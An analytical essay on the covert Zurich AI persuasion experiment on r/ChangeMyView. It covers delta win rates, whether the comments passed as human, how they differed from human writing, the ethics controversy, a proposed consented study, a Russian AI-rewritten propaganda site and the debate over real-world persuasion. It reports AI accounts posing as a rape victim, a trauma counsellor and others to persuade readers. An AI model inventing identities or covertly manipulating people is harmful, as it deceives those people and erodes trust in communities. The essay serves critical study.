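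| Replies | Won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human direct replies | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

The 3% average is easy to beat because it includes everyone who replied, even people who wrote a hasty sentence. The comparison with experts is much more demanding, and the generic and personalised replies still did better than nearly all the experts. The accounts usually replied within the first hour, but the researchers found that replying early didn't explain their success.

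A bigger problem is that the researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. If posters who were unmoved by the replies deleted their posts more often, the AI rates are too high. It is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI accounts received roughly 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Counting every discarded post as a failure would lower their overall rate from about 15% to 6.6%, which is still more than double the human rate. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller than the "three to six times" reported in the draft.

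Personal details made almost no difference, but the fine-tuned model won only about half as many deltas as the others. In other studies, fine-tuning on real tweets and replies often made a model's writing harder to detect, but nobody measured whether the fine-tuned replies in this experiment seemed any more human. Sounding like the forum may have made them less persuasive, but fine-tuning may also have weakened GPT-4o's arguments. The tournament could also choose among replies by only one model in the fine-tuned condition, compared with three in the generic condition.

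### Did the comments pass?

The researchers wrote that r/ChangeMyView users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and suggested that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But after the experiment became public, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

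Both statements could be true, because the researchers were describing what users wrote in public and Lee was describing Reddit's own systems. Those systems may have flagged the accounts for their behaviour rather than their writing, since a platform can see far more about an account than its text. Lee also said that Reddit didn't know about the experiment until after it had taken place, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The company could have caught individual accounts without realising that they were connected or that a university ran them.

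Neither statement gives a detection rate. "Many" might mean 10 accounts or 30, and Lee gave no figure for how often the same systems flag real people. Reddit also had a reason to present its systems as effective, just as the researchers had a reason to present their accounts as convincing.

The users' silence is even harder to interpret, since nobody asked them anything. Someone who suspects a bot can ignore it, vote it down or report it privately. An open accusation is rude if it's wrong, and moderators who remove uncivil comments might well remove it. Some accusations could also have been in the threads people deleted.

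A rough calculation shows how little the silence rules out. Suppose a share *s* of posters suspected that the reply came from an AI, and a share *a* of those who suspected it said so in public. If there were no accusations on *n* posts, then with 95% confidence

$$s\times a \leq \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,061 posts, the limit is about 0.28%. If half of the posters who suspected an AI would have said so, very few can have suspected one. But if only one in a hundred would have said so, as many as 28% of posters could have suspected an AI without anyone making an accusation.

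Even a reliable count of accusations would have to be compared with how often human comments are accused, because some real users also get accused on a forum where people already worry about bots. The AI comments would pass only if they attracted suspicion about as rarely as human ones. The deltas don't show whether the comments passed either, since an AI can persuade people who know it is an AI.

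### How the comments differed from human ones

After the disclosure, Reddit let the moderators publish an archive of the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used it to study how the accounts argued. They had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each comment:

| Feature | Share of 1,532 comments |
|---|---|
| Targets or claims any identity | 67% |
| Targets an identity, such as a religion or nationality | 46% |
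| Claims an identity for the writer | 43% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93% |
| Agrees or concedes something | 73% |
| Appeals to an outside authority, such as a law or report | 75% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 65% |
| Claims formal credentials | 4% |

Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied on personal experience more often than on outside sources. The AI accounts appealed to both far more often. The earlier studies also found that people agreed and disagreed in roughly equal proportions.

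If the human figures apply to similar comments, this difference alone would help a detector. Fewer than half of the human comments appealed to any authority, let alone an outside one. With equal numbers of human and AI comments, a judge who answered "machine" whenever a comment appealed to an outside authority would be right more than 62% of the time. That implies a total variation distance of at least 0.25.

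The comparison has weaknesses. The human figures come from other samples, and Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison with human comments in the same threads. The typical AI comment was 226 words long, which leaves more room to cite reports than a short human reply does. The forum also requires direct replies to challenge the post, so a 93% rate of disagreement isn't surprising. If the human samples included replies further down the thread, where people are free to agree, some of the contrast comes from where the comments appeared.

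The targeting labels also seem broader than their definition, which covers references to the other person's own characteristics. In the examples Jaidka and Ahmed print, mentions of teenagers and American tourists count as targeting, so many of the comments in that 46% may only have discussed a group of people.

A reply can win a delta despite differences like these because the original poster sees only one of the 1,532 comments. It isn't unusual for one person to cite a report, concede a point and then disagree. The pattern appears only when someone compares many comments by the AI accounts with many by people, and even then it may look like the work of an experienced debater. Some of these habits, such as citing outside sources, may also have made the comments persuasive.

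The archive doesn't identify which model or condition produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed's figures combine comments from at least three models plus the fine-tuned one. As a result, they can't be used to test whether the fine-tuned comments were closer to the forum's own writing than the generic ones, which would be the most useful comparison for judging whether the comments could pass as human.

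### Invented lives

Some accounts claimed personal experiences that an AI could not have had. According to the moderators, one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft's description of the method doesn't mention invented identities, although a researcher had read every comment. Jaidka and Ahmed note that, according to public disclosures, the researchers had instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

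These claims probably helped the accounts seem genuine, but a test that asks judges to label writing "human" or "machine" would miss part of the deception. A person could also pretend to be a trauma counsellor, and a reader who correctly judged the comment to be human-written would still be deceived. Forum readers care whether a writer is human partly because they want to know whether the writer's story is true.

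The accounts used personal experience in 65% of comments and formal credentials in only 4%. Both are hard to check on an anonymous forum, but people usually hesitate to question a stranger's account of being raped. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A delta doesn't show whether a poster changed their view because the argument was good or because they believed it came from a survivor.

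Someone could compare how often the archived comments won deltas when they claimed an identity and when they didn't. The result would only be suggestive, because the models may have invented identities mainly on personal subjects, where posters could be easier or harder to persuade anyway.

### Objections, defence and outcome

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The two sides discussed it for more than a month before the moderators told the community about it on 26 April. The moderators objected that the accounts had broken rules against bots and undisclosed AI, and that nobody had asked the users for consent. The researchers had also used posters' Reddit history to profile them without permission.

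Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) collected reactions from other researchers. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could still do its job if its members can no longer trust that they are talking to people.

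The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment, and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules. They also pointed out that malicious actors could already use the same models to manipulate elections or incite hatred.

That last point is a good argument for studying AI persuasion on real forums, but a weak one for doing so without permission. Labelling each AI comment would have ruined a test of covert persuasion, but the researchers could have asked the moderators beforehand without ruining it. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderation team gladly helps researchers who approach it first. The moderators might have refused, but their consent would only have been meaningful if they could refuse.

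The moderators were less convincing when they argued that the study was unnecessary because OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data. Unlike OpenAI's test, the Zurich study measured whether the posters themselves changed their minds, but that doesn't settle whether the researchers were entitled to measure this.

The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the project would be "exceptionally" challenging. It advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers admitted that they had broken the forum's rules. The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers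 then decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. It also improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The judgement that the risks were minimal seems to have been based mainly on harm to individuals, such as trauma. Gilbert's objection concerns harm to the community, and Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ethical rules built around individual consent can miss this kind of harm. For example, a user who never read an AI comment could still lose a place where they trusted the other members.

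### A field test with consent

Researchers could test whether AI replies pass as human on a real forum without repeating any of this. The moderators would agree to the study, and members who joined would know that some replies they received over the next six months might come from an AI. A week after each discussion, the poster would see some of the human and AI replies to their post and say which ones they thought an AI had written. The study would also record which replies had won deltas, so it would measure passing and persuasion separately, using the same posts and readers.

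Asking for consent has the drawback of making people more suspicious, but it also makes the test harder for AI to pass. If people who expect some AI replies still can't tell them from human ones, people who expect none are unlikely to do better. Researchers could also give some participants only human replies for the whole six months, to see how often suspicion alone leads people to accuse a human of being an AI.

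The AI wouldn't need to invent personal experiences either. Volunteers could supply true ones, and the model could write up half of them and the volunteers the rest. Readers would then see a true story whoever wrote it. This would also separate the effect of who wrote the words from the effect of whether the story was real, which the Zurich experiment mixed together.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that supports ethical research on technology and society, has gathered several guides for such work, including a review of ethical questions in research on Reddit.

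### A propaganda site before and after AI

Propagandists don't seek ethics approval before using AI, and one group left evidence of when it started. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Morgan Wack and colleagues of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and that a BBC investigation had linked to a Russian operation. At first, the site copied most of its articles from other outlets. From about 20 September 2023, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them, sometimes leaving parts of the prompt in the published text.

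Wack and colleagues collected nearly 23,000 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site more than doubled its daily output and covered a much wider range of subjects. The researchers then gave 880 American adults articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, published either before or after the change. The two groups of readers did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site.

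The readers rated credibility and agreement, not authorship, so this doesn't show that the AI articles passed as human writing. It also doesn't establish that the two sets were equally credible, because if the readers were split evenly, the survey would more likely than not have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The older articles were copied from partisan outlets and state media, so matching them was probably not very hard.

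The study is more useful as evidence about the labour savings that CREST's guide had warned of. DC Weekly more than doubled its output with no obvious loss of credibility, even though its staff carelessly published their own prompts. Wack and colleagues couldn't see inside the operation, so they couldn't rule out that it also hired more people or changed in other ways at the same time.

### Where are the large effects?

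*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) argues that AI has not had the visible influence outside experiments that we would expect if it were so persuasive. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, from 2024, described five, and none had gained much of an audience.

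Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments agree to have a long conversation and read what the AI writes, whereas persuaders normally have to compete for attention. A voter, for example, can delete a text message without opening it.

The Zurich experiment is the best reply to this. Its posters were unpaid and didn't know they were being studied, yet they awarded the AI accounts far more deltas than they usually gave people. Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, finds the experiment more realistic than laboratory studies partly because it was unethical, since people who use AI for serious manipulation will lie too. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) also contrasts the accounts' 98th-percentile ranking with GPT-4o's ranking of about the 78th on OpenAI's test. That comparison is unreliable because OpenAI ranked individual replies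 by raters' scores, while the Zurich researchers ranked each experimental condition against users by how often it won deltas.

Another reply is that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with charitable donations. But Linch points out that those donations were tiny, so the result may not apply to larger decisions.

The Zurich experiment addresses only half of Tadepalli's argument. It shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory who don't know they are being studied. But users of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to challenge them and expect to read the replies, so they gave the replies the attention that Tadepalli says is missing elsewhere. Linch also gives real-world evidence more weight than experiments overall, and ranks current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader in persuasiveness.

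The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who replies to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If 1.7% of the voters it texts reply, the average shift among all the voters it texts is 0.17 points, which no election poll could detect. A four-point polling error has too many possible causes to show that AI persuasion failed. AI advertisements are also a poor test of AI conversation, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements.

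Known influence operations are a biased sample too. OpenAI could report only on operations it had caught, so one whose accounts everyone took for ordinary people might never appear in its reports. This isn't evidence that successful operations exist, but a list of discovered accounts can't show how often undiscovered ones persuade anyone. The 2024 operations also used models much weaker than today's.

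Passing as human could matter most for getting attention. A voter may ignore a text from a campaign's chatbot but read a reply from someone who seems to share their hobby. The Zurich experiment can't show how large this advantage is, because all of its AI accounts posed as people. To measure it, an experiment would need to run openly labelled AI accounts alongside unlabelled ones, with the forum's consent, and count how many people read and answer each.
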